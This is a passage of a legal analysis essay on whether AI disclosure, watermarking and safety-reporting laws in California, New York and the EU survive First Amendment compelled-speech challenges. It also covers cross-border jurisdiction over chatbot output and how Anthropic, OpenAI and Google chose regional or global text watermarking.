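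In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), three Ninth Circuit judges reversed that decision. They accepted that terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that a company's opinions about its policies, and its reasons for them, were not. Whether a post quoting campus protesters counts as hate speech is a political judgment. When California argued that the law was only a transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They wrote that a disclosure does not become commercial because it might influence customers, since otherwise a state could make a company publish its managers' political affiliations. California also pointed out that a company without such policies did not have to adopt any, but the judges thought this did not change the nature of the speech.

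California did not argue that the reports could pass strict scrutiny. The judges mentioned milder rules, such as requiring a company to say whether it moderates a category, without having to define that category, or to publish a sample of removed posts, but they did not promise to uphold them. They did not rule on the parts of AB 587 that required companies to report their terms of service and enforcement methods but named no category. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the parts the judges had blocked.

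Courts are therefore more likely to uphold a law requiring a company to disclose how its system works than one requiring it to disclose what it considers disinformation. A law on AI training data raises the question of how far courts will apply that distinction.

### xAI and the training-data summaries

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they trained it on. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, the dates of collection, and whether they include personal information, purchased data or copyrighted material. The law contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

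xAI sued in December 2025. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He had to choose a test first. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he classified the law as a duty to inform the public directly, rather than a duty to report to the government. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, that meant strict scrutiny unless the summaries were commercial speech.

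Bernal concluded that they probably were, because they help customers compare models. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data, which is not a political concern. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence Grok's views by exposing "biased" data. The judge replied that this language came from a labour federation that supported the bill and was not in the law.

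Bernal was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because he thought the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* too rarely outside misleading advertisements. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his warning that the company still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing". More evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state demanded more than it needed.

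The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and the duty remains in force. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in a brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). One outside brief supporting the state, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), urges the judges to apply *Zauderer* instead of *Central Hudson*. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

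Her question is hard for the state to answer. Bernal's main reason was that the summaries help people choose a model, which is close to the reasoning that *X Corp.* rejected with its example of the managers' politics. California can answer that training data, unlike a manager's vote, is part of the product, as ingredients are part of a loaf of bread. xAI can reply that choosing data is more like an editor choosing what to print. Barthold made a similar comparison when he argued that a model's output is its developer's speech.

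Some of the 12 topics are easier to defend than others. The size of a dataset, or whether the developer bought it, is plainly a fact. But one topic asks why the developer cleaned or changed the data. A truthful answer might be that it removed material it considered racist, and the court in *X Corp.* gave more protection to a company's reasons than to its rules. A court could therefore uphold most of the list but object to that item.

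The summaries that companies have published weaken both sides' arguments. OpenAI and xAI name only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from other companies. Summaries that vague can hardly reveal a trade secret, but they also tell customers little, which weakens California's case because *Central Hudson* requires a law to advance its purpose directly. If California demanded more detail, the summaries would be more useful but would also burden companies more.

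The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief that defends California's disclosure law on free speech grounds. The brief argues that a few large companies control information about systems that shape what people read, and that disclosure helps users judge those systems as citizens as well as consumers. That is a good reason to want such laws, but it may not help California in court, because a disclosure looks less like commercial speech the more it matters to people as citizens rather than as customers.

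### California's marking law

The California AI Transparency Act is the closest American equivalent to Article 50's marking duty. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942 and in 2025 postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day most of Article 50 began to apply. It covers images, video and audio but not text. At first it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers had to embed an invisible mark, offer users an optional visible label, and run a free tool for checking whether their system had made a file (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)).

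Less than two months later, California rewrote the law. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September, removed the user threshold and the visible label but kept the invisible mark. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes such as cropping need no mark. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning, and the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

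State officials can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that left one system unmarked for a year could owe $1,825,000. Under the 2025 amendments, large platforms must look for these marks and show users what they find from January 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders must offer similar marks from 2028.

Without the visible label, the duty on providers is easier to defend, because it concerns a fact about the provider's own product and a viewer sees nothing unless somebody checks the file. The identifier is a possible weakness, since a provider that kept records could use it to trace an image to an account. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous leaflets. SB 1000 reduces the risk of tracing by generally prohibiting the checking tool from revealing personal information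 without consent.

The platforms' duty is harder to classify. A platform that displays "made with AI" beside a user's video is describing that user's speech, whereas the disclosure in Zauderer concerned the lawyer's own fees. But the platform only passes on information already in the file, applies the same rule to every subject, and remains free to add its own comment.

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

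California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

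Incident reporting is the easiest of these duties to defend. The reports describe what happened, concern the company's own system and go to officials who may have to act on them. Governments have long required similar reports from the makers of cars, drugs and aircraft.

A published risk assessment is hard to call "purely factual" because it contains judgments, and people in the industry disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. A challenger would cite *X Corp.* and the glyphosate ruling. But SB 53 lets each developer describe its own methods and, unlike the glyphosate warning, does not make it call its product dangerous. It also does not require developers to say which opinions or posts are harmful. Courts have also treated some explanations as factual. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that one court applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying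 back their own shares.

SB 53 would probably survive if a court treated the frameworks as product information. If the court instead saw them as a company's opinions on a public controversy, it would apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but a developer could argue that a confidential report to a regulator would work as well as a public one.

### The federal order of December 2025

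The Trump administration uses the compelled speech argument against state AI laws. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them. It also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list the most burdensome ones, including laws that compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission was then to consider a single federal standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws.

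An order of this kind cannot cancel a state law, because only Congress, a court or an agency acting within powers that Congress gave it can. The order's instructions to the task force list interference with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations and a general clause for laws that are "otherwise unlawful". They do not mention speech, so a compelled speech claim would belong under the general clause. The Justice Department repeated those grounds in the memo that created the task force.

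In its first case against a state AI law, the Justice Department relied on equal protection rather than compelled speech. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April over an act on algorithmic discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* lists the company's claims, including that the act's disclosure demands compel speech. The department asked to join on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It based its equal protection claim on the act's exemption for tools that promote diversity (LexisNexis, 2026). The department probably chose this claim because a federal statute allows the attorney general to join equal protection suits about race, sex or religion, and there is no such statute for free speech. Minnesota's nudification law, which the department has also opposed in court,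 bans an output and requires no disclosure.

For now, companies will have to bring most compelled speech claims themselves. Their argument could also limit federal rules, because the First Amendment binds the federal government as much as the states. If xAI persuaded the courts that requiring a training-data summary calls for strict scrutiny, a federal disclosure standard would face the same test. So would a bill now before the House that would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency rules for training data.

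### Article 50 in an American court

Suppose that Congress copied the four Article 50 duties that concern speech, and added a yearly report on a model's risks to civic discourse, borrowed from Article 34 of the DSA. An American court would probably treat them like this:

| Duty | Commercial speech? | Probable test | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Yes, for an ordinary product | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
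| Machine-readable mark | Probably | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Upheld for images, sound and video; less certain for text |
| Visible label on a deepfake in an advertisement for a product | Yes | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Visible label on a political or satirical deepfake | No | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |
| Label on AI text about matters of public interest | Usually not | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |
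| Yearly report on risks to civic discourse | No | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |

The chatbot notice is the disclosure most likely to be upheld, since "you are talking to an AI" is true, short and about the company's own product. It would survive even if the Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception, because its purpose is to stop users mistaking software for a person. California has already passed a law of this kind for large businesses, and it takes effect in 2027 (Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026)).

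A developer of interactive fiction could object that repeated reminders spoil the story, and a court might limit how often a state can require them. A bot that canvasses for a political candidate is not selling anything, so *Zauderer* would not apply. But the justices remarked in *Riley* that a state could still make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals, and a short statement that the caller is an AI is very similar. Article 50's additional requirement that an agent name the person it acts for would be legally riskier in politics because of *McIntyre*.

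Opponents of the machine-readable mark have two good arguments. They can argue that it falls outside *Zauderer* because consumers cannot see it, so it does not inform them. The state can respond that free checking tools let anyone read the mark. Opponents can also argue that the mark forces the user, and not just the company, to carry a government message in her own work. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate. But the motto was a visible statement of belief, while a mark that only software can read expresses no belief.

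Under *Central Hudson* the state would have to show that marks help in practice. That would be easier to show for images and voices than for text, because thoroughly rewriting a text removes its mark. A court might decide that marking text does too little good to justify requiring it. California avoided this problem by leaving text out of its requirement.

Whether a state can require a visible label on a deepfake depends on who is speaking. If a company advertises an investment with a synthetic celebrity, a label corrects a misleading offer, as Ohio's rule did. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026. A satirist like Christopher Kohls is not offering anything for sale, and his speech is fully protected even on a paid channel. To make him add a label, the state would have to prove that nothing milder would work, and the invisible mark and checking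 tool are obvious alternatives. Even Article 50's lighter rule for satire would put an official note beside a joke lasting a few seconds, much like the statement beside "Choose Life".

The best precedent for the state is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Eight justices upheld a rule that required a group to say in its television advertisements about a candidate that it was responsible for them, although the statement took four seconds and some of the advertisements lasted only ten. They applied a test milder than strict scrutiny, reasoning that voters benefit from knowing who is speaking. A state could argue that voters also benefit from knowing that AI altered a message. Challengers would probably answer that a sponsor's name identifies the speaker, while an "altered by AI" label encourages viewers to doubt the message. Even so, a short label required only on paid campaign advertisements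 would have a fair chance of being upheld, but one required on all political deepfakes would not.

The text duty would have the government tell publishers how to describe their own articles. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Article 50's exception for text that an editor has reviewed reduces the burden on newspapers. In America it would also give challengers an argument, because a reviewed article can still be entirely AI-generated, and judges distrust laws that exempt much of what they target. A government could reply that no human speaks through an automated news site, but somebody chose to publish the text there, and that person has free speech rights.

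The risk report would fail for the reasons in *X Corp.* and in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring companies to report on online risks to children. A developer cannot say how its model affects civic discourse without deciding which political answers are harmful. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued in *NetChoice* that such duties also hinder access to news, because they push companies to remove whatever the state might call harmful.

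Supporters can fairly object that a company should not escape disclosure by building a product that deals in political opinions. A legislature could partly address that concern by asking for facts, such as how often the model gave a wrong polling date in a fixed set of tests. California is also requiring independent child safety audits of companion chatbots under SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit of whether age checks work would be a factual report about a product, but an audit of whether the conversations themselves are bad for children would raise the *NetChoice* objection again, with the auditor making the judgment instead of the company.

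## Which country's law reaches an answer

Large chatbots are available in most countries, and each country's judges apply their own law to them. The same answer can therefore be legal in the country where a user reads it and a crime in the country where someone posts it. Four questions, taken in order, show which laws matter.

| Question | Rules that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Where does the company offer the system? | The AI Act's duties on providers; the DSA; California's AB 2013, which covers systems offered to Californians |
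| Where is the user? | The AI Act's duties on deployers; criminal law on what the user publishes |
| Where do people use the output? | The AI Act's clause on foreign companies; much national law on defamation and hate speech |
| Where can a court or regulator make somebody pay? | All of the above, since a fine means little if nobody can collect it |

### What the AI Act and the DSA cover

The AI Act's rule on scope, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, covers foreign companies in two ways. A provider that puts a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based, so OpenAI has the same marking duty as Mistral in Paris. A provider or deployer outside the EU must also comply if the system's output "is used in the Union". If an agency in Chicago uses an image generator not sold in Europe to put a deepfake of a celebrity in an advertisement for Spanish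 television, it must label the deepfake, because the agency is a deployer and people in Spain see the result.

The AI Act is less clear about output that reaches the EU by accident. Article 2 does not mention the company's intentions, but the matching recital covers only output "intended to be used" in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls this difference slight but material. It also contrasts the Act with the GDPR, which generally applies to companies established outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

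If a developer offers a chatbot only in Brazil and a customer in São Paulo emails one of its answers to Lisbon, the article's wording covers the developer but the recital's does not. Under *Nilsson*, a recital cannot override an article, but judges use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "used" is unclear. They would probably choose the narrower meaning, because otherwise a developer could not know whether the Act applied to it until its customers had sent their emails.

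The DSA applies to services that companies offer to people or businesses in the EU, wherever the company is based. The service needs a substantial connection to the EU, such as an office there, a significant number of users relative to the population, or marketing aimed at a member state in its language or currency. A website that Europeans can open is not enough on its own. OpenAI clearly qualifies, given how many people use ChatGPT in the EU. A company without an EU office must appoint a legal representative there, whom the authorities can hold liable for its breaches.

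### Removal in Europe or everywhere

Even when European law applies, a judge has to decide how far an order should extend. The EU's Court of Justice considered this twice in the autumn of 2019.

*Google v. CNIL* arose after CNIL, the French data protection authority, ordered Google to remove certain search results about individuals from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and CNIL fined it €100,000. The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law required removal from the versions for all member states, along with measures to stop or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the results through other versions. EU law did not require worldwide removal, because many countries do not recognise a right to be delisted or balance it differently against the public's interest in information. But EU law did not forbid worldwide removal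 either, so a national authority could order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards. In 2020 France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine because no French law had given CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, a Facebook user had called the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a corrupt oaf and a member of a "fascist party". The Court held that EU law allowed an Austrian judge to order Facebook to remove the comment, and equivalent ones, worldwide. The order had to respect international law, but the Court did not explain what that required.

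The DSA has since required that authorities' orders to online intermediaries about illegal content cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. Under a recital, an order should in principle apply only in the country that issued it, unless the content is illegal directly under EU law or the rights at stake need wider protection. This limit may not help a chatbot's provider, because if judges follow the Munich court and treat an AI answer as the company's own statement, the company is not an intermediary for that answer.

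### The American defences

The First Amendment restricts American governments, so it is no defence in a European court, but it helps a company when somebody asks an American court to enforce a European decision.

The best-known dispute began in Paris in 2000. LICRA, an anti-racism group, and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo because French users could see Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Experts told the judge that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and he ordered the company to make those auctions inaccessible from France or pay 100,000 francs a day. A federal judge in California ruled in 2001 that the First Amendment made the order unenforceable in the United States. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 2006 without settling the free speech question. Three of its 11 judges thought that American courts had no jurisdiction over the French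 groups, and three more thought the dispute was premature, partly because nobody had tried to collect the penalty. By then Yahoo had banned most Nazi items under its own rules. The 2001 ruling no longer stands, so *Yahoo v. LICRA* does not prove that American courts will block European speech orders.

Congress provided a firmer defence against foreign libel judgments in the SPEECH Act of 2010, after an English court had awarded damages against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold 23 copies in England. Under the act, an American court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. A judgment against an online service must also be consistent with Section 230. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers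 Texas and Mississippi refused under the act to enforce a Canadian judgment against a Mississippi blogger.

The act covers only defamation and similar claims, so it does not apply to a fine under the DSA or a conviction for hate speech. Those fall under an older rule that American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. The European Commission could not collect X's €120 million fine through a court in Texas.

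Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision that imposes a fine can be enforced in the member states much like a court judgment. Officials can seize a company's European bank accounts or the money that European customers owe it, and no American judge can stop them. An American ruling also did not free Google from a Canadian order. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its results worldwide, and a federal judge in California held that Section 230 made the order unenforceable in the United States. A Canadian judge then left the order in place, because the American ruling did not oblige Google to show the websites.

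European regulators have less power over companies with no business in Europe. The data protection authorities of France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition firm, €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The leading chatbot companies cannot refuse to comply in the same way without giving up their European subscribers.

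### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

Since 2025 the American government has treated European speech rules as a threat to Americans. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) reported that a presidential memorandum that February included the Digital Services Act (DSA) in a review of foreign measures against American technology companies.

The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee then published two staff reports. For the first, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), dated 25 July, it subpoenaed nine technology companies for their correspondence with foreign officials. The second, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), dated 3 February, reports that the majority subpoenaed OpenAI on 5 November 2025. In its announcement of the second report, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American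 Speech* (2026), the majority says that the Commission has pressed platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 to change rules that apply worldwide.

The argument about worldwide rules is the strongest part of the case. Platforms usually write one set of content rules for everyone, so European pressure on those rules can affect a post that one American writes for another. But the DSA did not bind the largest platforms until 2023, so some of these meetings must have concerned voluntary commitments. The committee also describes X's fine as retaliation for protecting free speech, though the fine concerned transparency. It puts the fine at nearly 6% of X's worldwide revenue, which is correct only if one leaves out Elon Musk's other companies.

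The committee's Democrats answered the first report in *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They compare the DSA to American laws that make platforms remove child abuse images and pirated material. The comparison fits the DSA's rules on illegal content better than its duty to reduce risks, which also covers lawful speech.

On 21 August 2025, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson warned technology companies that they might break American law by following European law too widely (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*). The 13 recipients included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, which all offer chatbots (the full list is in PYMNTS's *FTC Says Tech Companies Must Protect Americans' Privacy and Data*). Ferguson relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. He argued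 that Americans do not expect a company to censor them to satisfy a foreign power, so a company that does so may deceive them, especially if it hides the reason. He also thought that applying foreign speech rules to people outside the foreign country might be unfair.

A company can largely answer the charge of deception by stating openly that it applies one rule everywhere. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the agency must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighs it. Ferguson would also have to contend with *Moody*, because an American agency that punishes a company for preferring the European rule is regulating the company's own expression. In practice, the letter makes it look safer to treat European and American users separately.

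In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners it held responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. On 23 December it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had written to Musk before Musk's interview with Trump (Associated Press, *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*, 2025). The European Commission condemned the decision and defended its "sovereign right to regulate", as quoted in the ABA Journal. In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026), Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called the accusation of censorship disinformation. In July 2026 a federal court in Washington ruled against the policy. *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (Masnick, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning that the State Department was itself the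 censor, because it was punishing people for their speech and associations as researchers of disinformation.

The US and the EU also mean different things by censorship. The First Amendment binds only the state, but The Regulatory Review explains that the EU recognises a "horizontal effect" of fundamental rights, meaning that private companies can threaten them too. On that view, a rule that makes a platform justify its deletions protects speech.

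Trade threats have had more weight than the legal arguments, though they have been less closely tied to speech. In December 2025 the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European services if the EU did not change course (MacRumors, *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*, 2025). US lawmakers asked for a formal investigation of the DSA in July 2026 (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). On 24 July Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices, but his immediate complaint was an €890 million competition fine on Google. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and the reversal of the EU's fines (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

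The US Department of Justice applied on 24 September to support X's challenge to its fine. It objected in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the Commission reached American companies outside its jurisdiction and ignored the legal separation between a company and its owners. The fine is based on the turnover of everything Musk controls or of X's holding company, and Musk is liable alongside the companies. The objection about jurisdiction is weak, since X serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary and EU competition law has long treated companies under common control as one. Holding an owner personally liable is more unusual. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that protecting citizens by law was the EU's "sovereign right" and told reporters that the case would not affect trade talks, as Cook and Chan reported.

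Neither side had given way by early December. In November the USTR (2026), the American trade office, proposed tariffs after finding that 14 economies had too much manufacturing capacity, a finding that does not concern speech rules. EU goods would face a 15% tariff, and comments are due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Also in November, the European Commission (2026) reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA, and its finding against Meta followed on 3 December. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies running services under the strictest DSA duties are not American.

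### From Texas to Leipzig

Suppose a woman in Austin asks an American chatbot for a short post denying the Holocaust, and the chatbot writes one. She sends it to a friend in Leipzig, who puts it on his public Facebook page. Nobody has broken the law in Texas, where denial is a protected viewpoint.

The friend faces the greatest legal risk. German law punishes public Holocaust denial with up to five years in prison if the denial is liable to disturb the public peace. He published the text in Germany, and it does not help him that a machine wrote it. The AI Act does not add to his liability, because its labelling duty exempts personal use.

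Facebook offers its service in Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime. Once it receives a sufficiently precise report of a post denying the Holocaust, it must act promptly or risk losing the DSA's protection for companies that host other people's posts. Because the offence comes from German law, a German order would normally apply only in Germany, and Texans could still read the post. If Meta deleted it everywhere only because of Germany, it would be doing what Ferguson warned against. But Meta banned Holocaust denial under its own rules in 2020, and *Moody* protects that decision.

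The woman sent a private message, which is not public denial of the Holocaust. If she had posted the text in a German Facebook group herself, the answer would be less certain. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ban on Holocaust denial to Frederick Töben, who had published denial on an Australian website and was arrested while visiting Germany. The court took a narrower view of acts abroad in 2016. Parliament extended the law to acts abroad from 2021, but only for offenders who are German or live mainly in Germany. A Texan with no such ties would probably escape conviction. The United States would not extradite her in any case, since the treaty requires the act to be a crime in both countries.

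The chatbot's provider sells its service in the EU, so the AI Act requires the text to carry a machine-readable mark if it is long enough to hold one. The Act does not prohibit output that denies the Holocaust. German criminal law punishes people rather than companies, and the model gave its answer privately to someone in Texas. Prosecutors would have more reason to investigate the provider's staff if the model gave the same answer publicly to Germans, as Grok did to French readers.

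Suppose instead that the answer accused a Leipzig builder of fraud. He could sue the friend, and probably the provider, in Germany. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice let a businessman living in Germany sue the *New York Times* there over an online article about him. The provider would argue that it had answered one person in Texas and that the friend had spread the accusation. If the builder won €10,000, he could collect it from the provider's German revenue. If the provider had no assets in Europe, he would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and the SPEECH Act would require him to show that he would also have won under American law. He would then have to prove fault, which Mark Walters failed to do in Georgia.

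## One model for everyone or a version for each region

A company that sells the same chatbot in Austin and Leipzig has to decide whether it should behave the same way in both cities. The company can follow the strictest law everywhere, or it can build versions that behave differently depending on where the user is. Scholars call it the Brussels effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper or easier than several.

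### Six places to make the change

A provider can vary its product by region at several stages, from training the model to deciding where to sell it. In the table below, leakage means that people outside the region get the regional behaviour, or people inside it do not.

| What the provider varies | Cost | How easily it can undo the change | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | High: a second model to train, test and run | Weeks, with new tests | Low on its own service; unlimited if it publishes the model |
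| System instructions, the hidden text a model receives before the user's prompt | Very low | Minutes | High: the model may misapply them, and business customers write their own |
| Output filter, software that checks each answer | Moderate: each country's law needs its own filter | Hours or days | Moderate: it misses some illegal answers and blocks some lawful ones |
| Watermark | Very low for each answer | Minutes | High: people carry unmarked text across borders |
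| Feature switch, such as turning off image editing | Low, plus lost sales of that feature | Minutes | Moderate: it depends on locating the user |
| Withheld launch | Nothing to build, but no sales in the region | Quick to reverse, though customers may have gone elsewhere | Moderate, for the same reason |

Training a second model costs the most because the provider has to test it as thoroughly as the first. A model that learns to refuse one subject may also start refusing related ones. The other five methods don't change the model, so most companies will try them first.

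The Chinese company DeepSeek's app has two layers that affect its answers, a filter in the app and the training of the R1 model. Anyone can download R1, so in January 2025 *Wired* compared the app with copies of the model running elsewhere. The app sometimes began to answer a sensitive question about China and then deleted the answer. The copies did not do this because they lacked the filter, but some of their answers still followed the Chinese government's line because of the model's training.

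Companies already withhold products and features by region. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the Italian data protection authority objected to it. Meta's 2024 licence for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. OpenAI's October release notes (2026) list the user's region among the things that determine what people can do with its GPT-6.1 Terra model.

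All these methods work better when the provider knows where the user is. In a consumer app, the provider can see the user's internet address and often a billing address. But many people use a model through another company's software, which connects to the model through an interface called an API. If a software firm in Ohio runs a writing assistant for customers in Lyon, the model's provider may see only a server in Ohio. This helps explain why two companies responded differently to the same EU rule.

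### Anthropic marks text everywhere, OpenAI in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act requires Anthropic and OpenAI to put a machine-readable mark on text, and both signed the code of practice that explains how. Their choices are the closest thing to a natural experiment on the Brussels effect.

Anthropic marks text from its supported models wherever it offers Claude. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. GeekWire noted that users cannot switch it off. In August Anthropic said it marked text worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and promised to keep evaluating other approaches. By November it had added marks to older models, but its policy was still worldwide.

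The explanation puzzled Raschka, who asked why Anthropic could not mark text only for EU users, since the method needs no retraining. Someone replied that the AI Act also covers output used in the EU. That would be a sensible reason to mark everything, but Anthropic did not give it. Raschka is right that a watermark is easy to switch on or off, but deciding when to do so is probably harder, because Anthropic sells through so many intermediaries that it often cannot tell where the reader is.

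On 5 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, would start marking text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the marking as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". The company said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and that starting in one region would let it learn from real use and feedback. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI did not say what makes a user's output eligible.

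OpenAI's API customers in any country can turn on the mark for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI said this lets them decide how marking fits their own transparency obligations. The company thus relies on location when it can see the user and otherwise leaves the decision to the customer. This has some basis in the AI Act, because a firm that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name is normally the chatbot's provider and must mark the output itself. But if the firm forgets to turn on the mark, its European users get unmarked text. A firm that builds on Claude gets the mark automatically, although Anthropic still tells such firms to check what Article 50 requires of them.

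OpenAI had not changed its plan by early November, when TIMEWELL (2026), which publishes guides to AI, described the position as "EU-first, rolling out". Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI has not said whether its watermark will become the default worldwide.

The same EU law applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, so it cannot explain why Anthropic marks text generated for American users and OpenAI, which made its decision two months later, does not. This weakens the press's reading of Anthropic's decision as a clear case of Brussels making rules for the world. Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) made this claim in its headline, and The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) described the decision as a further example of EU rules shaping products far outside the EU.

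Other differences between the two companies complicate the comparison, though. OpenAI acted after Anthropic and could see how users reacted to Anthropic's plan, which had drawn complaints from writers such as John Gruber. OpenAI also uses its own watermark, textGrain, and had a particular reason to worry about customers. According to Search Engine Journal, an OpenAI survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use it less if it watermarked their text, and the company shelved an earlier text watermark in 2024. When OpenAI announced its new plan, the software developer Reece (2026) called the whole thing "largely misguided" and hoped it would not expand.

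Comparing OpenAI's treatment of images and text is useful because the company is the same. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes marks on images and audio from ChatGPT and the API, and mentions no regional limit. The company began attaching signed metadata to images in 2024, before any law required it. Few people mind if software can tell that a picture came from ChatGPT, and anyone can check with OpenAI's public tool. But many users present ChatGPT's text as their own writing, so OpenAI might lose customers by marking it. OpenAI therefore marks images worldwide but text only in the EU.

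American law may also have played a part. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, links Anthropic's marks to new transparency rules in California as well as Europe. But California's marking law doesn't cover text, so it gives companies a second reason to mark pictures everywhere, but not text generated for Americans.

### Google and xAI

Google has used its SynthID method to mark text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, two years before Article 50 required it. Google developed the method and has an interest in seeing it become a standard. It may also have been preparing for the AI Act, which the EU had nearly finished by then, but the timing makes it hard to credit the law with the decision. Because Gemini can produce text, images, sound and video, Google has to mark all four, as United Nations University notes.

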